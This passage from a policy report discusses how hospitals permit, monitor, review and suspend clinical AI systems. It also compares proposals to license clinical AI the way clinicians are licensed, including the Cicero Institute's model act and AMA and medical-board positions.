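| Evidence | Six months in the background, with both pass marks met and 12% of messages escalated |
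| Owners | The head nurse and an IT analyst, both named, each with a deputy |
| Approved by | Chief medical officer, security lead, privacy officer and chief executive, 1 December 2026 |
| Next review | 1 March 2027, then every three months; permission expires on 1 December 2027 |
| Suspension | One missed emergency, or two clinical questions answered without a nurse in a monthly sample. Any nurse on duty can pause the system, and only the committee can restart it. Nurses answer all messages in the meantime |

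By the rule of three, meeting either pass mark suggests a true failure rate below 1%. Staff can write test emergencies with little effort, so there is little excuse for using only 20. But the test covers only the kinds of message staff think of, and a real patient may describe a heart attack as bad indigestion.

The suspension rule also needs to be checked for how often chance alone would trigger it. If the system wrongly answers a clinical question in 0.2% of the replies it sends alone, a monthly sample of 150 will contain two or more such replies about once every 27 months. If the rate rises to 2%, the rule has an 80% chance of stopping the system in the first month.

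The specimen is looser than either the handbook or KHI would allow. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* requires a clinician to approve any message to a patient that an AI drafts. KHI puts every tool that processes identifiable health information in its highest-risk tier, where a licensed clinician reviews all outputs. Under that rule, a nurse would have to approve a reply confirming a patient's appointment time. This seems to confuse privacy risk with clinical risk. The main danger in handling appointment data is a leak, and a nurse's review does very little to prevent one. There is also a danger of treating a clinical question as an administrative one, which the monthly sample is there to detect.

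KHI also suggests a sample statement for the patient's medical record, which describes the AI's contribution and adds that the decision was "made independently by the attending physician based on full clinical assessment". If the software inserts this statement automatically, it will appear even when the physician barely looked at the case. A log of what the physician opened, and for how long, would be better evidence.

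If the clinic's committee misses a review date, the system keeps running. An expiry date prevents this because someone has to make the case for permission again once it expires.

### What should reopen the decision?

Mount Sinai reviews each patient care tool at least every three months for its first two years. Serious problems can arise between these reviews, so some events should prompt an immediate review.

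A change in what the system does is the clearest reason to review it. Mount Sinai re-evaluates a tool after a "material" change to it or its use, but doesn't define the word. KHI requires the hospital to move a tool to a higher risk tier as soon as it becomes more automated, and to meet that tier's requirements before using it again. For the message system, sending treatment replies without a nurse's approval would clearly count as a change in what it does. A change to its instructions should also count, even if the model stays the same, because one new sentence could alter which messages it escalates.

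Old evidence may not apply to new kinds of patients. If the clinic starts treating children, parents will write on their behalf and describe different emergencies. A system tested only on messages from adults might miss the danger when a parent writes that a baby hasn't had a wet nappy all day.

The system's behaviour can also drift without any deliberate change. The system in the specimen escalated 12% of messages during testing. If the underlying rate stayed the same, then at 2,000 messages a week the weekly figure would fall between about 10.5% and 13.5% in 19 weeks out of 20. A drop to 8% would need an explanation. Patients might be asking simpler questions, or the system might be missing emergencies, and someone would have to read the messages to find out which.

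A rising agreement rate deserves as much suspicion as a falling one. If nurses edited 20% of the drafts in January and 2% in June, the drafts may have improved, or, as *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* warns, the nurses may have started approving them without checking. The clinic could find out by putting a few deliberate errors in the drafts and seeing whether the nurses catch them.

A serious incident should reopen the decision the same day. KHI requires staff to report possible patient harm immediately and tell the chief nursing officer within an hour. Recognising that AI was involved is harder. Joyce and colleagues point out that patients often don't know a hospital is using AI, so their complaints may not mention it. Someone might complain that the clinic ignored a message about chest pain, and a manager might blame the receptionist. Some health systems therefore have a governance team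 member or AI specialist review any safety report that might involve a clinical AI tool.

A change in the law can make a system illegal even if it works well. For example, if the clinic's state adopted the Illinois rules on therapy, the committee would have to check whether the system could still legally give a sympathetic reply to a distressed patient.

### When the developer updates the model

Hospitals often depend on the developer to tell them about updates. The Joint Commission and CHAI recommend a channel for these notices, so that staff know when to run an unplanned check. KHI's sample contract goes further and requires the vendor to report material changes before making them. The clinic needs that advance notice to run its 300 test emergencies through the new version before any patient uses it.

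The FDA authorises some medical device updates in advance. *Clinical Domain*, another chapter of the handbook, describes the agency's December 2024 guidance on predetermined change control plans. Device rules were traditionally written for products that stay the same, so they don't suit software that learns from new data. In a change control plan, the developer specifies which changes it intends to make, how far they may go, and how well the new version must perform before release. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the developer can make those changes without a new application.

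An eye-disease test might have a plan that lets the developer retrain it on new photographs, as long as its sensitivity and specificity stay above set levels. The plan wouldn't normally let the developer remove the clinician who confirms the results, because that would change who makes the diagnosis, and therefore the intended use that the FDA authorised.

These plans are a reasonable compromise, since requiring a full application for every small improvement would leave patients with older and possibly worse software. But they also allow a hospital's AI to change without a new decision by the FDA, and the developer may have met its performance target on patients unlike the hospital's. A hospital should therefore ask for the plan before it signs the contract and decide which of the listed changes will require a local test.

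Software that isn't a medical device has no such plan. If the message system falls outside device law, the hospital's contract and record may be the only controls on its updates. *Clinical Domain* warns that a hospital that builds its own model may be operating an uncleared medical device, even if it never sells the software.

### Does authority ever shrink?

Most of these procedures concern how a system gains permission. The April 2026 proposal by Zabolotnii and colleagues is a clear example. They argue that clinical AI should earn its authority through evidence, and they define three levels:

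- At Level 1, the AI watches for discrepancies and alerts people.
- At Level 2, it recommends actions and helps prepare messages, and humans review everything it produces.
- At Level 3, it takes a limited direct part in operations, within defined uses and under continued supervision.

The message system would be at Level 2 for treatment replies and Level 3 for appointments.

Zabolotnii and colleagues also list measurements that could support these decisions, including the share of outputs that reviewers change, the share of escalations that were needed, the gap between the AI's confidence and its accuracy, and how stable all of these remain over time. Another, which they call autonomy boundary compliance, is the share of the AI's actions that stayed within its permissions. It is especially useful because even one unauthorised action shows that the written limit is not being enforced.

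But the proposal sets no thresholds for these measurements, so it does not make clear what would count as "convincing" evidence for Level 3. It also has no rule for moving a system down a level. This omission is strange because the paper compares clinical AI to a measuring instrument that needs regular recalibration, and a laboratory stops using an inaccurate instrument until it is fixed.

The rule for reducing a system's authority can differ from the rule for granting it. In the specimen, the system needs 300 replies without a mistake to gain permission and loses it after two mistakes in 150 replies. This imbalance makes sense if returning to full review takes little extra work and continuing with a faulty system could do serious harm. But a department that depends on the system may be reluctant to record the second mistake, so someone outside the department should read the sample.

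The clinic also needs enough staff to take the work back. If the system sends 1,200 of the 2,000 weekly replies on its own, and a nurse would need two minutes for each, suspending it adds 40 hours of nursing work a week. A clinic that cut a full-time nursing post when the system arrived will find it very hard to switch the system off, even if its record is poor.

Public accounts of hospitals reducing an AI system's autonomy are hard to find. Michigan Medicine's charter covers how the committee endorses or defers a proposal, but has no procedure for withdrawing an endorsement. The clearest documented reduction was in Utah, which removed flecainide and butalbital from the drugs that Doctronic's AI may renew. A good procedure should allow this kind of change, which limited the AI without ending the pilot. This was an easy case, though, because the AI had never renewed either drug without a physician's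 approval.

### How many hospitals check their AI?

Many American hospitals that use AI don't test it on their own patients. *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* (Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen, 2026) cites a survey published in 2025 in which 61% of hospitals using AI or predictive models had checked accuracy locally, and only 44% had used their own data to check for bias. These figures are weak evidence of continued monitoring, because a hospital that tested a model once before installing it could count among the 61%.

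*Implementing AI in Academic Medicine* cites another 2025 survey, in which 84% of US health systems had some kind of AI steering committee, but only 10% had an automated inventory of the AI tools in clinical use. Others may keep a list by hand, but it can easily go out of date, especially when a supplier adds AI features to software the hospital already owns.

Cost explains some of this. Nearly two-thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds. Palmieri and colleagues doubt that many small hospitals can carry out their own bias audits, and question whether thousands of hospitals should each repeat the same work. A central laboratory could test a model's accuracy more cheaply, but it couldn't find out whether a particular clinic's on-call nurse answers within 15 minutes, so some checks have to remain local.

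The pressure on hospitals to improve is still fairly weak. When Palmieri and colleagues wrote, the Joint Commission hadn't made its AI guidance a condition of accreditation, which hospitals need in order to bill insurers. In June 2026 it launched a voluntary certification programme instead, according to Digital Health Insights' *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification* (2026). The programme assesses a hospital's governance, safeguards, monitoring and training. It doesn't validate individual AI products (Healthcare Innovation, *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*), so a certified hospital could still have a poor message system.

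Courts may provide more pressure. Palmieri and colleagues expect the guidance to influence what judges consider reasonable care, and think physicians could use it to argue that responsibility lies with the hospital. A hospital's written limit could then count for or against it, depending on whether the hospital kept to it. If a clinic promises to read 150 replies a month and reads none, its record will be evidence against it. Utah's chatbot law already gives a company a legal defence only if it follows the safety policy it filed.

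A hospital that can't monitor an AI system properly should give it less autonomy. The hospital could begin by letting the AI sort messages into queues and leaving every reply to staff. This would still save time and would need much less evidence than letting the AI answer patients.

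## Should clinical AI be licensed in the way clinicians are?

A small hospital that hires a doctor relies on the state's licence instead of testing the doctor's knowledge of anatomy, then decides which procedures the doctor may perform there. Several researchers and lobbyists want a similar arrangement for AI, so that a hospital without the staff to test a system could rely on a licence showing that someone else had tested it.

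### Two proposals from medical journals

Bressman, Shachar, Stern and Mehrotra proposed licensing in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in November 2025. According to a summary by Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, they object that device law works best for a tool that one manufacturer builds for a narrow task, such as classifying lung lesions. A generative AI product can do many tasks. One company may build the model, another adapt it and a third supply plug-ins, and device law doesn't make clear which is accountable.

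The proposed licence would follow the stages of a doctor's career. A system would first pass tests of specific skills, then work under supervision at accredited health systems, much as new doctors do in a residency. The licence would list what the system may do, for which patients and with how much autonomy. Each hospital would choose which of those functions to allow. Every year the system would take updated tests, and a board would review its clinical results. The board could put it on probation, require a fix, or suspend or revoke the licence, and a public database would list disciplined models.

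Bressman and colleagues would also tie liability to autonomy. The supervising clinician and the hospital would be liable for higher-risk functions, and the developer for lower-risk functions that the system performs more independently.

Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel published *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* in *JAMA* in April 2026. In an interview with Penn LDI, Bergman argues that helping existing clinicians work faster can't make up for a shortage of tens of thousands of physicians, so some AI has to work with little or no supervision. That requires a federal body that can certify it against a real performance standard. Bergman also criticises a White House order on reviewing powerful models because it focuses on the model rather than its use in clinics, where the risk to patients arises. Device authorisation has a milder form of the same weakness, since it covers a device's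 intended use but not a particular clinic's staff and patients.

Bergman's example is an AI system in a rural health centre that has lost most of its doctors. It would have to match or beat the median of recent human test-takers on all three parts of the US medical licensing exam, and pass any relevant specialty exams. It would then treat a set number of patients while clinicians reviewed its cases. Its first licence might let it take histories and recommend next steps in that setting, but not prescribe without a clinician. The licence would need renewal every year or two. A new Office of Clinical AI Oversight, funded by developers' fees, would run the licensing scheme.

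The exams would exclude very few products, because leading language models already answer such questions better than most doctors. A pass also shows less about software than about a person. Someone who can explain a rare kidney disease will almost certainly notice that a patient has listed the same drug twice under different names, but software might not. The supervised period therefore has to provide most of the evidence. It raises the same questions as Utah's 250 cases, including which patients it covers and whether reviewers can see the AI's answer before giving their own.

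### The nurse practitioner comparison

An older analogy compares AI with nurse practitioners, nurses with graduate training who can diagnose and prescribe. They pass national exams, but each American state decides how much a doctor must be involved. State laws follow three broad models:

- Full practice: the nurse practitioner diagnoses and prescribes on their own authority, as in roughly half of the states.
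- Reduced practice: they need a formal agreement with a doctor for at least part of their work, often prescribing.
- Restricted practice: a doctor must supervise or delegate their work throughout their career.

An AI system under the full practice model could renew prescriptions on its own within its licensed scope. Under reduced practice, it might renew blood pressure tablets on its own but need an agreement with a doctor to renew blood thinners. Under restricted practice, a doctor would supervise all of its work.

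Even under restricted practice, the supervising doctor rarely reviews a nurse practitioner's decisions in advance. The doctor typically reads some of the charts and is available to discuss difficult cases. If a state required doctors to supervise AI "like a nurse practitioner", patients might think a doctor approves each prescription when the law only required doctors to review a sample.

The analogy also shows that a licence doesn't settle how much autonomy to permit. A nurse practitioner who moves from a full-practice state to a restricted one loses autonomy without losing any skill. Doctors' and nurses' associations have fought over these rules for decades, and evidence about patients only partly explains why the rules differ between states. Rules for AI could vary in the same way under Bergman's plan, which would make federal certification binding on the states but leave scope of practice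 and supervision to them. A certified system might then prescribe alone in one state and need a doctor's signature in another.

### The Cicero Institute's model act

The Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, has written a model bill for state legislatures. The first version, *The AI Medical Services Act*, dates from January 2026, and *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) replaced it in August. The institute argues that developers now have to choose between waiting years for federal device approval and releasing unregulated consumer apps.

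The act would license a company, not a model. Each licence has a class, which depends on the kind of service:

- Class A covers clinical services that don't rely on FDA clearance.
- Class B covers software that the FDA has cleared or approved.
- Class C covers therapy, coaching and monitoring without diagnosis.

It also has an autonomy level:

- L0 is for exempt systems whose operators choose to get a licence anyway, for example so that insurers will pay for them.
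- L1 is for systems that only give advice, but about critical or urgent conditions and in a way that people rely on instead of their own judgement.
- L2 is for systems that act while a licensed person supervises and can intervene.
- L3 is for systems that act without a person supervising each case.

A program would need no licence to recommend renewing a blood pressure prescription, an L2 licence to send the renewal under a clinician's supervision, and an L3 licence to send it alone. These labels could easily cause confusion, because L3 on Ye and colleagues' scale means that the order waits for a signature.

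Class A is legally doubtful. The act describes autonomous clinical AI as a professional service "rather than a federally regulated commercial device", but a state can't exempt a product from federal law by renaming it. By its own terms, the act authorises nothing that federal law expressly prohibits. A Class A company would still depend on the FDA choosing not to intervene, as Doctronic does in Utah.

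A new company would get a provisional licence for two years, or less if it showed early that it met the benchmarks. To get a full licence, it would have to perform at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider". Courts use a similar test to judge individual cases, but it doesn't set a numerical threshold. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reports that Brian Anderson, who leads CHAI, asked at a conference whether 95%, 80% or 70% accuracy would be good enough for software that detects sepsis, and said nobody knows.

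The Cicero Institute cites nurse practitioners as a precedent, but they won independent practice state by state over several decades.

### What happens if the state is slow

The state would have 30 days to check that an application is complete and another 90 to decide, or 120 if the research needs a full ethics review. If the state missed the deadline, the company would automatically get a provisional licence after swearing that it met the minimum requirements. That licence would last until the state decided, or for 90 days at most.

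A deadline is reasonable, since an office could otherwise block a good product by ignoring it. But letting the AI operate unexamined when the office is late puts patients at risk. An AI that sends 1,000 renewals a week could send about 13,000 in 90 days before anyone at the state had finished reading its application. Refunding the company's fee, or letting it ask a court to order a decision, would also push the office to act, without exposing patients to an unexamined system.

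### Who could tighten the rules?

In the January version, an independent board of 11 would grant licences. Its members would include a physician, a nurse, a pharmacist, a psychologist, a hospital representative, an ethicist and a member of the public, plus four experts in fields such as technology, health administration or patient safety. In the August version, the director of the state's licensing division would grant licences, and a smaller board of nine would only advise. Four of the nine would have to be licensed health care providers, but none would have to be a physician. One would represent the public, and four would again be experts in technology and related fields. In both versions, the governor would appoint the members and could dismiss them at any time.

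Both versions require a two-thirds vote of the board for any general rule that materially restricts what licensed AI may do or makes it harder to enter the market. On the nine-member board, that means six votes, so the four providers and the public member could not pass a restriction if the four other experts opposed it. Such a rule would also need written findings that substantial evidence shows a risk to patients and that no less restrictive measure would address it.

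The August board therefore has more power to stop the director from tightening the rules than from granting a licence. The director could still restrict a single company during its provisional period, for example by capping its number of patients or requiring physicians to review a set number of cases, and could suspend a company whose results worsened. But the act presumes that AI services are allowed unless someone identifies a specific risk backed by data. That is the wrong presumption for rare, fatal errors, because the data may not exist until patients have died.

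A "right to try" clause weakens the caps further. It would let a company exceed limits on location and patient numbers for people who live in areas short of health professionals or have severe or multiple chronic conditions, given a physician's referral or attestation and informed consent. These people may have the most to gain from easier access, but a wrong prescription is also most dangerous for many of them, and the caps are meant to limit how many people an unproven system can harm.

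The act's supporters can fairly reply that doctors have an economic interest in strict rules, and that a simple majority might restrict AI to protect doctors' incomes. Azra Bihorac, a physician, points out in Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) that the two-thirds rule and the act's cap on some damages serve the economic interests of AI companies. The requirement for written evidence seems to protect against self-interested rules better than the supermajority does, because it tests the reason for a restriction rather than the number of votes for it.

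### Has any state passed it?

No state appears to have licensed clinical AI the way it licenses clinicians. Lawmakers introduced bills to do so in Idaho and Iowa in March 2026, and Nonalgorithmic reports that neither passed. Iowa Public Radio's *House bill would expand AI use in health care* (2026) reports that a lobbyist for independent physicians wanted a trained human to remain as a safety check, and that only the Cicero Institute's lobbyist spoke for the Iowa bill.

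Idaho's bill reached the House Business Committee on 25 March, the last action listed in FastDemocracy's *H 945* (2026). Miller (2026), in *House Bill 945*, scored it −6 for the Idaho Freedom Foundation, which marks bills down for creating new agencies and programmes.

The proposal may now reach more states. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a group of conservative state legislators and businesses, circulates model bills. It has posted a member's draft, the *Clinical AI Services Act*, that is nearly identical to the August version. The draft becomes official policy only if a task force and then the legislators on ALEC's board approve it.

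A bill in Congress from Representative David Schweikert would let AI count as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs if the FDA has approved it and the state has authorised it, according to ABC News' *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs* (2025). Unlike a Class A licence, the bill would require federal approval first.

### Where the analogy fails

A company can copy its software to treat far more patients than one doctor can see. Suppose each doctor has a 1% chance of not knowing about a dangerous drug interaction, and 1,000 doctors each treat 100 patients at risk from it. About ten doctors won't know about the interaction, and about 1,000 patients will get the wrong prescription. If one AI system with the same 1% chance treats all 100,000 patients, the expected number of wrong prescriptions is still 1,000, but the actual number will be either zero or 100,000.

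The reply is that people are more likely to notice a mistake when it happens thousands of times, and that the developer can correct it everywhere at once. Finding and retraining ten unidentified doctors would be much harder. This reply is good if harm appears quickly, but weaker if harm takes a year to appear. An AI licence should therefore limit the number of patients and raise the limit as evidence accumulates, which a doctor's licence does not need to do.

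A developer can also replace a model overnight, while a doctor's knowledge changes slowly, so a licence for AI has to name a version. Retesting once a year, as Bressman and colleagues suggest, could miss several updates. But software is much easier to retest than a person. A regulator could run 10,000 written cases through a new version in a night, while a doctor spending 15 minutes on each would need 2,500 hours, or more than a year of full-time work. If the AI made no serious errors, the rule of three would put its rate of serious errors on such cases below 0.03%, with 95% confidence. The regulator would have to keep the cases secret so that developers couldn't train on them, and written cases still wouldn't show how well the system works with patients who forget their symptoms.

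Investigators also need to know which version made a decision. Cicero's January act would require companies to keep a copy of every version for two years, including the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The August act exempts components that the company can't access, such as another developer's language model. But many products run on such models, so investigators might be unable to reproduce the decision that harmed a patient. The state could require the model's developer to keep the copy instead.

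Discipline is the hardest part of the analogy to defend. A doctor who might lose their livelihood has a strong reason to be careful, and a board can question them about what they did. Bihorac objects that Cicero's licence binds a company, which can pay a fine or lose its licence, while software makes the decision. But states already license pharmacies and hospitals, and companies respond to the threat of closure. A pharmacy is probably a better model for licensing AI than a doctor, because the state can act against both the business and the pharmacist in charge.

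Cicero's act includes only part of that model. The company must name a physician as medical director, but the appointment doesn't automatically make the director liable for what the AI does, and no other licensing board could discipline a doctor merely for taking part. The director might still be liable for their own careless oversight. A stronger law would specify what the director must check and hold them accountable for failing to check it.

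Suspension is also harder to use against a large AI service. A few thousand patients may need to find another doctor when a state suspends theirs, but suspending an AI system that treats 200,000 people cuts them all off on the same day, so officials may hesitate even when the evidence is strong. Cicero's act requires a plan to transfer patients' records within 72 hours. States should also require a plan for renewing patients' prescriptions, before a service grows too large to suspend.

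### What medical groups want

The AMA rejects the idea that AI can hold a physician's licence, a policy covered in its *Who can be licensed as a physician?*. In June 2026 it adopted the position that AI should assist doctors, not make decisions autonomously. Yet according to Nonalgorithmic, the AMA's October framework discusses "licensure" for AI, which a footnote defines as authorisation to work in a defined clinical capacity, not to practise medicine. Bressman and colleagues propose something fairly close to this. The dispute is therefore partly about the word "licence", though the AMA would still generally keep a physician involved.

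Some doctors want stricter limits on clinical AI. *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (Tyroch, 2026), a resolution submitted to the AMA's section for private practices, asked the association to draft laws to stop AI from replacing physicians in prescribing or managing care. The resolution reprints existing AMA policy that, with few exceptions, a "qualified human" should be able to override AI in medical decisions. It defines a qualified human as a physician who could provide the same service without AI. A nurse practitioner who renews blood pressure prescriptions every day wouldn't count, which suggests the policy protects physicians' authority as well as patients.

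State medical boards are starting to take positions too. The Washington Medical Commission proposed a statement that AI can't hold a medical licence under current law, and the AMA supported it. But the AMA objected to a companion policy that would make physicians fully responsible for harm from AI tools, even when their employer required the tool or the tool was at fault. The AMA's *Aug 28 2026 State Advocacy Update* (2026) argues that this policy would lead physicians to use AI as little as possible.

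The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) advises state medical boards but doesn't issue licences. In May, it set up a working group to study AI that acts with little or no physician supervision (FSMB, *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup*, 2026). In July, 11 organisations urged the federation to push boards to oppose AI prescription renewals until someone had reviewed their safety and legality (Public Citizen, *Group Sign on Letter to the Federation of State Medical Boards*, 2026).

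In December the Federation called for tighter oversight of AI that diagnoses patients or renews prescriptions, and for holding it to the standards that apply to doctors (Landi, 2026, *Medical boards group calls for tighter oversight, accountability for autonomous clinical AI*). These recommendations have no force until state boards adopt them. In a state that passed Cicero's act, the medical board couldn't impose them on a licensed AI company, because only the licensing division's director could regulate the company.
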